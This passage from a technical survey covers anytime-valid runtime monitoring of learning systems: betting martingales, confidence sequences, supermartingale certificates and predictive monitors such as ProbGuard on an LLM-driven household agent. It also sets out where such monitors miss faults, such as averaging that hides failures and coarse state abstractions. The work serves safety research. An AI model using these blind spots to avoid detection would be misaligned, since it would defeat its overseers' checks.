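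Maximizing long-run growth is also the wrong goal when time is short, and the warehouse robot keeps each policy for only 100 deliveries. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) points out that most betting methods assume an endless stream of observations, and that a hard limit on the number of observations calls for different bets.

### Harms that must not happen once

Nine entries into a closed area may be tolerable if the area is usually empty. If each entry could kill somebody, the alarm comes far too late, and no betting strategy can raise it before the first violation. This is because the hypothesis that the risk is at most 2% includes a risk of zero. A robot with zero risk always has a clean record, so a monitor that raised an alarm on a clean record would be certain to raise a false alarm for that robot.

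A stricter limit makes the monitor more sensitive but does not remove this obstacle. If the tolerated risk is one in a million, a stake of 25 multiplies the wealth by 26 after a violation and reduces it by only 0.0025% after each clean episode. A single violation anywhere in the first 10,000 episodes then triggers the alarm, which may prevent a second accident.

For such harms the operator needs another safeguard, such as a shield, or a milder event to count. For example, the monitor could count how often the robot comes within half a metre of a closed area. The nine events before the alarm would then be near misses, but the guarantee would also apply only to near misses. Whether near misses become more frequent before the harm does depends on the robot and the warehouse, and can't be determined from Ville's inequality.

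### Intervals that hold at every time

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each time, that all contain their targets with a stated probability. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of being right at every time, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at each time taken separately. The operator can therefore look at a confidence sequence whenever they like and stop for any reason, and the guarantee still holds.

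If the risk is constant, betting gives a confidence sequence directly. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) runs a separate betting game against every possible value of the mean. At any moment, the interval consists of the values against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 times the starting wealth. The game against the true mean is fair, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the interval ever excludes it is at most 5%.

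The running average risk Aₜ is a moving target, but a similar argument works. The differences Xᵢ − rᵢ, whose average is Vₜ − Aₜ, have an expected value of zero given the past. Each Xᵢ is also between 0 and 1, and a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma then shows that the expected value of exp(λ(Xᵢ − rᵢ)) is at most exp(λ²/8). It follows that

Lₜ = exp(λt(Vₜ − Aₜ) − λ²t/8)

is a test supermartingale for any fixed λ. Ville's inequality keeps it below 40 at all times with a probability of at least 97.5%. Taking logarithms gives

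Vₜ − Aₜ < ln 40/(λt) + λ/8.

Reversing the signs in the same argument gives a limit on Aₜ − Vₜ. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of ever failing, so there is at least a 95% chance that both hold at all times. The monitor cannot calculate Lₜ because it never observes the risks, but it can calculate the interval.

The half-width of this interval never falls below λ/8. With the λ that gives the narrowest interval at 1,000 deliveries, the half-width is 4.3 percentage points at that stage and still 2.4 points at 10,000. Averaging the supermartingales for many values of λ gives another supermartingale, whose interval does shrink towards zero width. Howard and colleagues use this method and another called stitching, which divides time into longer and longer stretches and uses a different λ in each. They show that a good mixture gives an interval less than twice as wide as an ordinary one. They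 estimate averages of conditional expectations, so, like Choe and Ramdas, they don't need to assume independence or a constant mean.

### Alignment Monitoring

*Alignment Monitoring* applies these tools to a running system. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues checks whether a probabilistic model still predicts a system's next state well. It gives each prediction a score and reports an interval for the average expected score so far. The half-width of the interval is

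εₜ = [√(2.13·N·g + 1.76·σ²·g²) + 1.33·σ·g] / t, with g = 2 ln(π ln N / √6) + ln(2/δ).

Here δ is the permitted error probability, and σ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. N is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. When the scores vary little, N is small and the interval is narrow.

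The guarantee requires that the scores stay within known limits and that the true distribution of the next state is settled before the model makes its prediction. The system does not have to be stationary. The formula also works for the warehouse robot if violations, recorded as 0 or 1, replace the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval then contains the running average risk at every time.

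With a violation rate of 2% and δ = 0.05, N is about 20 after 1,000 deliveries and 196 after 10,000. The half-width falls from about 2.7 percentage points to 0.7 over the same span. The printed formula contains a mistake, because N starts at 1, where ln N is zero and g is undefined. The formula comes from stitching, which divides the permitted error among successive stretches. *Time-Uniform Confidence Spheres for Means of Random Vectors* (2023) gives the usual shares, which are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Deriving the formula with these shares gives 1 + ln N in place of ln N, and the half-widths become 2.9 and 0.7 points.

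The following table compares half-widths, in percentage points, for a violation rate of 2% and 95% confidence.

| Method | 1,000 deliveries | 10,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval, valid for one check | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| One value of λ, chosen for 1,000 deliveries | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Mixture over λ, tuned for 1,000 deliveries | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Formula of Henzinger and colleagues as printed | 2.7 | 0.7 |

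The formula gives a narrower interval than the two methods above it because they allow for the largest variation possible between 0 and 1, and violations at a rate of 2% vary much less. Its interval is still two to three times as wide as the ordinary one. Choe and Ramdas note that mixtures usually give narrower intervals than stitching in practice, so a designer could reduce the width somewhat by using a mixture, which takes more computation.

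At 1,000 deliveries, the interval runs from 0 to almost 5%, which is too wide to show whether the average is within the 2% limit. Even if the observed rate is 1%, the upper end stays above 2% until about 3,500 deliveries. By then the robot has used 35 policies, and the interval describes their average rate.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on eight Markov chains from PRISM, a standard collection of verification problems. They created faulty models by distorting the transition probabilities, then measured how many observations a monitor that compares two models needed to determine which predicted better. When they made likely transitions unlikely and vice versa, the monitor identified the faulty model after 29 to 78 observations on average, depending on the system and the comparison. Milder random errors took longer to detect. On three of the eight systems, the monitor could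 not tell the faulty model from the true one within 1,000 observations. Each update took about a quarter of a millisecond even with a million possible next states, and memory use did not grow with the number of observations.

These tests support the claim that the monitor is fast, but averaging can hide a fault completely. In Kurečka and colleagues' windy line, moves to the left succeed 95% of the time and moves to the right 55%. If the agent moves both ways equally often, the average is 75%, which is what the model predicts. A score based only on the predicted probabilities then cannot detect the wind, however long it runs. The running average risk has the same weakness when some of a robot's routes are more dangerous than expected and others are safer.

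### A theorem for arbitrary data streams

A monitor may also bet on safety, so that its wealth grows when violations are rare. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, use such bets to reduce computation. Their system handles a stream of questions with two language models, a slow one that reasons at length and a fast one that answers directly. It uses the fast answer if an uncertainty score is below a threshold. The loss is the harm from using the fast answer instead of the slow one.

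The system can observe that loss only when it runs both models, so it sometimes runs the slow one even when the score is below the threshold. It divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which makes up for the losses it does not observe. For each candidate threshold, it keeps a wealth that grows when the estimated loss is below the permitted level ε. It then adopts the highest threshold whose wealth is large enough.

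The theorem for arbitrary streams makes no assumption about how the questions change over time, and an adversary may even choose them. With a probability of at least 1 − α, the threshold in use satisfies the following bound at every time:

(λ₁ρ₁ + … + λₜρₜ) / (λ₁ + … + λₜ) ≤ ε.

Here ρᵢ is the expected loss, given the past, that the current threshold would have caused on question i, and λᵢ is the stake that the monitor placed on that threshold at the time. The left side is an average of past risk that gives more weight to questions with larger stakes. If the stakes are equal, it is an ordinary running average.

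The proof shows where the weights come from. Yu and colleagues divide each betting factor by its expected value given the past. The product of these ratios is a fair game whatever the risks are, so Ville's inequality applies to it. What remains is the product of the expected values, and because 1 + x is never more than eˣ, this is at most

exp(λ₁(ε − ρ₁) + … + λₜ(ε − ρₜ)).

If the weighted average risk is above ε, the exponent is negative and the wealth is smaller than in the fair game. Large wealth is therefore unlikely unless the weighted average is at most ε. To cover all candidate thresholds at once, the proof divides the permitted error among them.

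The theorem does not bound the loss on the next question. A threshold with a good record can fail as soon as the questions change, and the bound still holds until enough losses accumulate. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues made the questions harder over time. A threshold fixed in advance on easier questions exceeded the permitted loss of 5%, while their adaptive system stayed below it. For practical use, however, they recommend a less cautious rule for choosing the threshold, and its proof assumes that all questions come from the same distribution. They cite this experiment as evidence that the rule also works when the questions change, which is encouraging about the method but does not test the theorem.

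The same argument applies to the warehouse robot's alarm. If the stakes are constant, a wealth of 20 is evidence that the running average risk is above 2%. If the stakes vary, it is evidence only that the average risk weighted by the stakes is above 2%, and hence that at least some episodes exceeded the limit. Choe and Ramdas warn about this difference in forecasting, where a test of the claim that one forecaster is never better than another can reject it because of a small advantage on Sundays alone. The difference can be useful for safety. In the earlier history of nine policies at 1% and a tenth at 10%, a monitor that saved its wealth and bet heavily after the last update could detect the tenth policy while the running average was still at 1.9%.

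To judge the current policy alone, the monitor can start a new wealth of 1 at each update, with a separate error probability each time. A policy with a risk of 10% would bring the wealth to 20 after about 36 deliveries, well before the next update. Showing that a policy is safe takes longer. Even if the monitor bets everything on safety, each clean delivery multiplies the wealth by only 1/0.98. Reaching 20 therefore takes 149 clean deliveries, the same number that the exact bound requires, and no policy stays in use that long.

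## Testing the assumptions behind a safety proof

If a policy is replaced after 100 deliveries, engineers don't have time to establish its safety by counting deliveries without incidents. They can instead prove a bound on the risk before the first delivery, using assumptions about how the robot and the warehouse behave from one step to the next. The monitor then has to test those assumptions, and every step provides some evidence.

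### From a single step to a whole run

Suppose the warehouse robot works in a long aisle with a closed area at one end. At each step it moves one cell, away from the closed area with probability 75% and towards it with probability 25%. It starts four cells away.

A safety certificate is a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every forbidden state.
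- From any permitted state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

If all three hold, the probability that the system stays safe forever is at least 1 − B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state.

In the aisle, B(x) = (1/3)ˣ is a certificate, where x is the number of cells to the closed area. At the closed area x is 0 and B is 1. A step away divides B by 3 and a step towards multiplies it by 3, so the expected value after one step is

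0.75 × B/3 + 0.25 × 3B = B.

The robot starts with B = 1/81, so its chance of ever entering the closed area is at most 1.2%, which is within the 2% limit.

The bound follows from Ville's inequality. Dividing B by its starting value, B(x₀), and freezing it if the robot enters the closed area gives a process that starts at 1 and is never negative. Given its history, its expected next value is no greater than its current value, so it is a test supermartingale. If the robot enters the closed area, the process reaches at least 1/B(x₀), and the probability of this is at most B(x₀).

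The bound is exact in the aisle example, but it can also be loose. One of the test systems in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* has a state x that must stay between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies x by 1 − x² and by a random factor drawn uniformly between −1 and 2. The square of that factor averages exactly 1, so B(x) = x² is a valid certificate. For a start at 0.4, it guarantees at least an 84% chance of staying inside. The state can never leave, because no step takes it more than 0.77 from zero.

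For complicated systems, engineers often train a neural network to serve as B and penalise it at sampled states where the conditions fail. They can build the first two conditions into the network's design, but the third may fail at states the training did not sample. Even a correct proof of the third condition depends on a model of the system, which may differ from the real system.

### Testing the condition on one trajectory

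The check is simple if the system is deterministic. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the certificate's values at successive states and issues a warning whenever they change in a way the proof rules out. The method then retrains the policy and the certificate together on the states that caused warnings.

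In a random system, a single increase in B does not show that the certificate is invalid. The aisle certificate is valid even though its value triples in a quarter of all steps. The monitor therefore has to bet, as in the previous section. It chooses a stake λ beforehand, and its wealth is multiplied at each step by 1 + λ × (change in B). If the expected change is zero or negative, the wealth is not expected to grow, whatever the stake.

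Suppose a policy update makes the robot move towards the closed area in 30% of steps instead of 25%. The expected value of B now rises by 13% per step, and the true risk is (0.3/0.7)⁴, or 3.4%. The bet that grows the wealth fastest multiplies it by 1.2 after a step towards the closed area and by 0.933 after a step away. Log-wealth then grows by an average of 0.0064 per step, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 470 steps. If the robot spends 20 steps in the aisle per delivery, this takes about 24 deliveries, in which we would expect less than one violation. A monitor that only counted violations would need about 750 deliveries and 25 violations to distinguish a risk of 3.4% from the 2% limit.

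However, the two alarms mean different things. If the robot moved towards the closed area in 25.5% of steps, the certificate would be invalid and a monitor that ran long enough would raise an alarm, even though the risk would be only 1.4%.

### The robot on the hill

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a general monitor for proofs of this kind, including proofs that a system will reach a goal. The running example is a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and stops when the distance is 1 or less. At each step it either moves forward by 0.01 or slips back by 0.01. On flat ground it slips a quarter of the time, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is the distance itself, and the condition is that it falls by at least 0.005 per step in expectation, which proves that the robot will reach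 the target.

The model leaves out a slope between distances 7 and 3, where the probability of slipping rises gradually to a maximum at distance 5 and then falls. After each step, the monitor assigns a score of 0.75 for a slip or −0.25 for a forward step. These scores average zero on flat ground and above zero on the slope. A stake of 0.4, for example, multiplies the wealth by 1.3 after a slip and by 0.9 after a forward step.

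In the strongest version tested, the robot slips half the time at the steepest point and makes no progress there on average. It still reaches the target with probability 1, but takes longer. The alarm means the proof has failed, but the goal may still be met.

The probability that the monitor raises an alarm before the condition first fails is at most δ. This is slightly stronger than the usual false-alarm guarantee because it holds even if the condition eventually fails.

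To detect failures quickly, the monitor has to predict when the next score is likely to be positive. Giacobbe and colleagues compare three ways to do this: weighting all remembered scores equally, favouring recent ones, and favouring scores from states near the present one. The monitor also keeps part of its initial wealth in reserve to open new accounts at regular intervals. An account opened late has not built up losses over a long safe period, as happened in the previous section, where such losses delayed the alarm by 1,800 deliveries.

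On the hill, equal weighting took a median of 588 steps to raise an alarm after the robot entered the slope. The best versions of the other two methods took 441 and 447. Crossing the slope takes about 800 steps even at the robot's normal pace, so all of these alarms come well after the trouble starts.

The choice matters more when the condition fails only in some places. In a simulated building whose heating had lost 8% of its effectiveness, the condition failed in about a quarter of steps but held on average over the run. The monitor that gave more weight to nearby states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while the other two raised none. As with the running average risk, good steps can offset bad ones, and this monitor avoids the problem by betting only where the bad steps occur.

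Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 pairs of neural policies and certificates under changed conditions. When the monitors checked only whether the certificate's expected value rose, the monitor that favoured nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs, and the others did so in about 11%. The monitors may have been right to raise no alarm in some runs, because a disturbance does not necessarily break the condition every time.

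### Stopping a robot arm

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* connects a similar monitor to an emergency stop. When the certificate was valid, the false-alarm rate stayed under the permitted 5% from every starting state. In one system, the researchers added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, and no run became unsafe. In another system with an invalid certificate, 43% of runs became unsafe without intervention, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

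The most realistic test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. In simulation, the arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. Leaving a box-shaped workspace counted as unsafe. The researchers ran 30 trials with each of six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 or 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force.

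| 180 runs with faults | No stop | Stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm left the workspace | 83 | 19 |
| Task completed | 12 | 10 |

In the runs without a stop, alarms that preceded an exit came a median of 52 steps (2.6 seconds) before it. In many of the failures that the monitor missed, the arm left the workspace quickly, within 35 to 39 steps. Checking the certificate and updating the wealth took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

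These are good results, but they depend on a looser guarantee than the nominal error rate of 10% suggests. To catch faults early, the researchers lowered the alarm threshold at the start of each run and let it rise to its usual level by the end. With this change, their theorem limits the probability of a false alarm to about 27%. With the usual threshold, which keeps the 10% limit, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19. The monitor raised no alarm in 30 runs without a fault, but by the exact formula behind the rule of three, that only supports an upper bound of 9.5% on the false alarm rate.

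The researchers also never proved the certificate valid for the healthy arm. They trained it on 20 fault-free runs, and the false-alarm theorem applies only if the condition holds. The certificate's input was 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including the objects' positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. The experiment compares stopping the arm only with not stopping it. A simpler rule, such as halting the arm near the edge of the workspace, might have prevented many of the same exits.

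### Testing a set of environment models

A monitor can instead test the model of the environment behind a safety proof. A model learned from limited data is almost certainly a little wrong, so engineers would learn little from an alarm about one exact model. Kurečka and colleagues therefore test a robust model, which allows a range of probabilities for each outcome. The hypothesis is that the true probabilities of the next state always lie within the allowed ranges, whatever the history and the action the agent has just chosen.

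On the windy line from the previous section, the model allows success rates of 65% to 85%, while the true rates are 95% for moves to the right and 55% for moves to the left. Suppose the agent always moves right, and the monitor's bet multiplies its wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. The model allows no expected payoff higher than

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

so the bet is fair. In the real wind, the average gain in log-wealth is

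0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045 per step,

and the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

The best possible bet pays the true probability of each outcome divided by the nearest probability the model allows. That is 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 for a success and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 for a slip, and the bet needs about 59 steps to detect the error. For moves to the left, the true probability of 55% is just as far outside the allowed range, but log-wealth grows by only about 0.021 per step on average, so the best bet needs about 141 steps. Detection time therefore depends on which moves the agent chooses. The earlier figure of 130 steps, for a gambler who knew about the wind, applies to an agent that chooses left 90% of the time.

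Among monitors that do not know about the wind, the average detection time for the same agent varies considerably with the information the monitor uses.

| Information used for the bet | Steps with the best fixed bet | Steps when learning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Present and next position | 175 | 350 |
| Only the probabilities the model predicted | 650 | 1,200 |
| Each cell and direction separately | – | 2,100 |

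The last monitor could eventually find the best bets, but it has to learn about the wind separately in each cell. The first monitor combines evidence from the whole line, and it does well because someone chose position as its input. A fault that varied with the floor's temperature would require choosing temperature instead.

The monitor in the middle row uses the scores from *Alignment Monitoring*. It observes whether the more likely or the less likely outcome occurred, but not the direction, so it cannot detect the wind when the agent moves both ways equally often.

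This blind spot is wide with the robust model, which allows any slip rate from 15% to 35%. In the wind, 45% of left moves and 5% of right moves slip, so the model is wrong for every move. But if an agent chooses its direction at random and goes left between 25% and 75% of the time, its overall slip rate is within the allowed range. Every fair bet that ignores direction then has an expected payoff of at most 1, so by Ville's inequality, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm.

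The main experiment covered 925 monitoring problems in 23 environments. Eighteen of the environments were Markov chains from the PRISM collection, and five were grids with wind that the model omits. Each problem had 300 runs of 10,000 steps. In the 148 problems where the environment matched the model, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Kurečka and colleagues compared detection on the 210,221 runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their own monitor missed 5.0% of these when it used only the predicted probabilities. The score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and the one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%. These miss rates would be higher for faults in general, because the comparison leaves out runs in which the informed monitor found nothing. On the grids, adding the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which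 their monitor detected the wind.

### What carries over to a new policy

The two kinds of monitor differ in what a policy update does to the hypothesis they test. The certificate's condition is about the agent and the environment together. If the policy π chooses action a in state x with probability π(a | x), the expected value of B after one step is

E[B(next state) | x] = Σₐ π(a | x) × E[B(next state) | x, a].

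Updating the policy changes the weights π(a | x), so the sum can rise above B(x) even if nothing in the warehouse has changed. In the aisle, a shift from 25% to 30% was enough to cause this. The new policy therefore needs a new certificate, or at least a proof that the old one still works.

The hypothesis of Kurečka and colleagues concerns only how the environment responds to the agent's actions. It doesn't include the policy π, so it places no restriction on how the agent chooses those actions. Updating the policy any number of times, even in the middle of an episode, therefore doesn't change whether the hypothesis is true, and the monitor can keep its wealth. If ten policies each make 100 deliveries, the monitor can use all 1,000 deliveries as evidence about the warehouse floor.

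This test does not check whether the policy is safe. A robot that drove into the closed area would trigger no alarm as long as its wheels gripped the floor as modelled. Someone still has to calculate each new policy's risk from the model, which is easy in the aisle example and very hard for a large neural network. Combining the test with a shield is more practical, because the shield's restrictions depend on the model and apply to every policy.

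An update can also weaken the test without making it invalid. On the windy line, if the agent learned to go left half the time instead of 90% of the time, the score-based monitor would not detect the wind. None of the experiments measures how often this happens with a real learner, because the Markov chains have no actions and the agents on the grids move at random throughout.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* handles updates by letting the policy and the certificate change only between episodes and restarting the wealth at 1 for each episode. This has two drawbacks. First, evidence never accumulates across episodes. In the aisle, even the best bet against the updated policy cannot bring the wealth to 20 within one 20-step delivery. Second, the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each episode, so 100 deliveries could produce five false alarms on average.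 To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, the operator would have to divide the permitted error among the deliveries, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000 and requires about 2.5 times as much log-wealth from each one.

The monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues could keep its wealth through an update, but its guarantee covers only alarms raised before the condition first fails. If one policy breaks the condition and a better one replaces it, evidence against the old policy may trigger an alarm during the new policy's deliveries.

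In the robot-arm experiment, the researchers kept the original certificate after the faults and adjusted the policy's commands to reverse the estimated distortion, so the arm moved much as it had before. It left the workspace in only one of 180 runs and completed 101 tasks. The original certificate might not have worked as well for a policy that had learned a different way to open the drawer, because the arm would have moved differently. In the system where the researchers retrained the policy itself, they retrained the certificate too.

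### When no alarm comes

A monitor that has raised no alarm has not proved the system safe, because it may have missed a failure. The false-alarm guarantee limits the chance of an alarm when the condition holds, but not how often the monitor misses a failure.

Some failures are too small to detect reliably. Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a standard linear controller by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step. In 50 runs of up to 32,768 observations, the best of their three monitors raised an alarm in only 19. When they weakened the controller by 20%, all three monitors raised an alarm in every run. Their theoretical bound on detection time helps explain this large difference, because halving the average score quadruples the number of observations required.

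The monitor also provides no evidence about states the system has not visited. The hill robot takes about 600 steps to get from distance 10 to the foot of the slope at distance 7. The condition holds at every state along the way, and the absence of an alarm is not evidence about the slope. This gap is more serious for a learning agent, because an update can send it to states that no earlier policy visited.

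*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) narrows the gap for deterministic systems. As the system runs, the paper's monitor calculates a region that contains every state reachable within a short time and verifies the certificate's condition throughout that region. A pass proves that the condition will hold for that period, and a failure comes early enough to switch to a fail-safe. Verifying a small region also takes much less computation than verifying the whole state space. A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions has a trillion points, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100. Unlike the betting monitors, the method requires a trustworthy model of the dynamics and a reliable limit on how far the system can move in the time allowed.

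Finally, a violation can occur even when every assumption is correct. In the aisle, one robot in 81 enters the closed area although the certificate's condition holds at each step. The proof allows for that risk, so a monitor that tests the proof's assumptions should not raise an alarm.

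## Predicting a violation from the episode so far

In the aisle example, a robot that has drifted to within one cell of the closed area has a 33% chance of entering it. The safety proof still holds and the policy's risk is still 1.2%, but an operator would want to stop that delivery. A predictive monitor is meant for such cases. It estimates the current episode's risk, qₛ, from what has happened so far and raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold.

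If the monitor stops every robot that is one cell from the closed area, two out of three of them would have stayed out anyway. For a predictive monitor, an alarm is false when the episode would have ended safely, so these stops are false alarms even if the estimate of 33% was exactly right.

### Hidden states and beliefs

If the monitor receives the robot's distance x from the closed area, it can calculate the risk in the aisle as (1/3)ˣ. Usually, however, part of the state is hidden. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The collision risk depends on the vehicles' actual positions, but the monitor receives only estimates from camera images.

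A hidden Markov model describes such a system by giving the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one and the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor keeps a belief, which is a probability for every hidden state, and updates it after each observation.

Suppose the monitor cannot observe how far the robot in the aisle is from the closed area. The robot started four cells away and moves towards the area in 25% of steps, and the monitor is programmed with both figures. A sensor reports the direction of each move and is right 80% of the time. The first report is "towards", and the monitor processes it in three stages.

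1. It predicts the new state from the model. Before the report, the robot is three cells away with probability 25% and five cells away with probability 75%.
2. It corrects the prediction. The report has probability 0.8 if the robot is at three cells and 0.2 if it is at five, so the probability of three cells rises to 0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 57%.
3. It averages the risk over the belief: 0.57 × (1/3)³ + 0.43 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 2.3%.

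A second "towards" raises the estimate to 4.3% and a third to 7.9%. If the first report had been "away", the estimate would have fallen to 0.7%.

The third step needs the risk from every hidden state. In larger models, the monitor calculates it backwards from a horizon of h steps. An unsafe state has a risk of 1. For any other state, the risk with h steps left is the average risk of its possible next states with h − 1 steps left, weighted by the probability of moving to each one.

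If the model is correct, no other estimate based on the same observations has a smaller mean squared error. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor that outputs this estimate the ideal monitor. It can still be wrong about an individual run, because a robot at three cells and a robot at five cells can produce the same reports.

### Learning the model from runs

Engineers rarely know the probabilities exactly, so Skurka and colleagues give each transition an interval of probabilities. Their monitor reports the highest risk under any model whose probabilities lie within the intervals. If the robot moves towards the closed area in 20% to 30% of steps, the risk after the first "towards" is between 0.8% and 5.5%, and the monitor reports 5.5%. Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor would.

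To learn the intervals, the method starts with very wide ones and narrows them with data from simulated runs. Suppose a state occurs N times and a certain transition follows k times. Each end of that transition's interval then becomes

(n × old end + k) / (n + N),

where n is the number of visits that the old interval counts for. As the number of runs grows without limit, the intervals converge to the true probabilities, provided that the model has the same states as the real system.

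Neither result gives the probability that an interval contains the truth after a finite number of runs, and that probability can be low. For example, with an initial interval of 1% to 99%, n = 10 and a true probability of 25%, one update with 100 visits gives an interval about nine percentage points wide that contains the true value about 68% of the time. With 1,000 visits, the interval is one point wide and contains the true value only about 28% of the time. The interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the experiments, the monitor was still conservative, probably because it uses the worst case at every transition at once.

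Narrow intervals are also a problem after a policy update. In the earlier example, the updated policy moves towards the closed area in 30% of steps. An interval of 20% to 30% still includes that rate, but one that had narrowed to between 24% and 26% on data from the old policy does not, so the monitor could underestimate the risk.

Skurka and colleagues tested their method on models of the plane, of one robot avoiding another, and of the board game snakes and ladders. They compared it with two monitors that learn to predict risk from observations, without a model of the system. One used regression, and the other used a neural network with conformal prediction, a calibration method explained below. All three learned from the same number of samples. The table below gives error rates averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. In this version of snakes and ladders, the learner did not have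 all of the system's variables.

| Monitor | Plane: violations missed | Plane: false alarms | Game: violations missed | Game: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5% | 16.4% | 68.9% | 4.3% |
| Learned intervals | 71.3% | 17.4% | 67.1% | 5.3% |
| Regression | 74.8% | 16.5% | 86.6% | 6.3% |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 38.3% | 50.3% | 50.6% | 49.3% |

The miss rates are high because the average includes thresholds near 1, at which a monitor rarely raises an alarm. The interval monitor stays close to the ideal one in both tests. On the plane, regression comes almost as close on average, although it fits less well at individual thresholds. The neural network's poor result is weak evidence about conformal prediction in general, since that monitor was designed for deterministic systems. The comparison also favours the interval method, whose learner was given the possible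 states and transitions in advance and could restart the simulator from states it had rarely visited.

The intervals made the monitor safer. An ordinary hidden Markov model, with a single estimate for each probability, underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs of one benchmark, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference was largest in a test with very rarely visited states, where the ordinary model sometimes rated high-risk runs as low-risk.

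Skurka and colleagues report in an appendix that no method learned a reasonable monitor on the two largest benchmarks. They suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were much rarer in these models. Violations should also be rare in any robot people are willing to deploy.

### ProbGuard

An agent driven by a language model has too many possible states to list, so *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reduces each moment to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. In one example, a household robot is cooking dinner when it gets a second task, such as fetching a package. It must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The answers define at most eight abstract states, and ProbGuard discards the impossible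 ones.

ProbGuard then records runs of the agent and counts how often one abstract state follows another. In the example, the robot turned the stove on after 31 of 184 visits to the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen", a probability of 17%. The standard version adds 1 to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the recorded runs does not get a probability of zero. If four states could follow, an unobserved one would get 1/(184 + 4), or 0.5%.

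The result is a Markov chain. For each abstract state, a program calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from then on. The monitor looks up this probability at each step and intervenes if it is below a threshold. In the household tests, the lookup took less than 50 milliseconds.

The method's error bound guarantees that, with enough runs, the calculated probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of at most ten percentage points at 95% confidence, Wang, Wei and colleagues estimate that the driving tests would need between 185 and 1,016 runs, and the household tests between 530 and 100,000 under a stronger version of the bound. They used 30 runs per scenario, too few for the bound to certify any of the models they tested. An error of ten points would also be far too large for checking a 2% limit.

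The household agent used the language model GPT-4o-mini. When the monitor predicted a violation, it either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response to a predicted violation | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
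| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent is a much better compromise, though one run in seven is still unsafe.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. In seven simulated scenarios, the monitor gave a warning before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on a set of safe runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, three of them less than a second before. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. Long warning times mean little at that setting, because a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would have the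 longest warning times.

Wang, Wei and colleagues call the monitor policy-agnostic because it works with any kind of decision-making program, but each chain describes the policy that produced its runs. ProbGuard collects those runs before deployment and does not update the chain afterwards, so if the agent keeps learning, the chain still describes the old policy.

### Two histories with the same summary

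ProbGuard's bound covers errors from having too few runs, but not errors from a poor choice of questions. It assumes that the current answers to those questions contain everything in the history that matters for the future.

Suppose the household robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on. In 95% of cases it returns after two minutes, and in the other 5% it stays away past the ten-minute limit. The answers are the same one minute and nine minutes after it leaves: "stove on", "not in the kitchen" and "away for less than ten minutes". The chain contains 95 returns for every five violations, so it estimates the risk at 5% both times. That is correct after one minute, but after nine the true risk is 100%. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor raises no alarm before the violation, and more data would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

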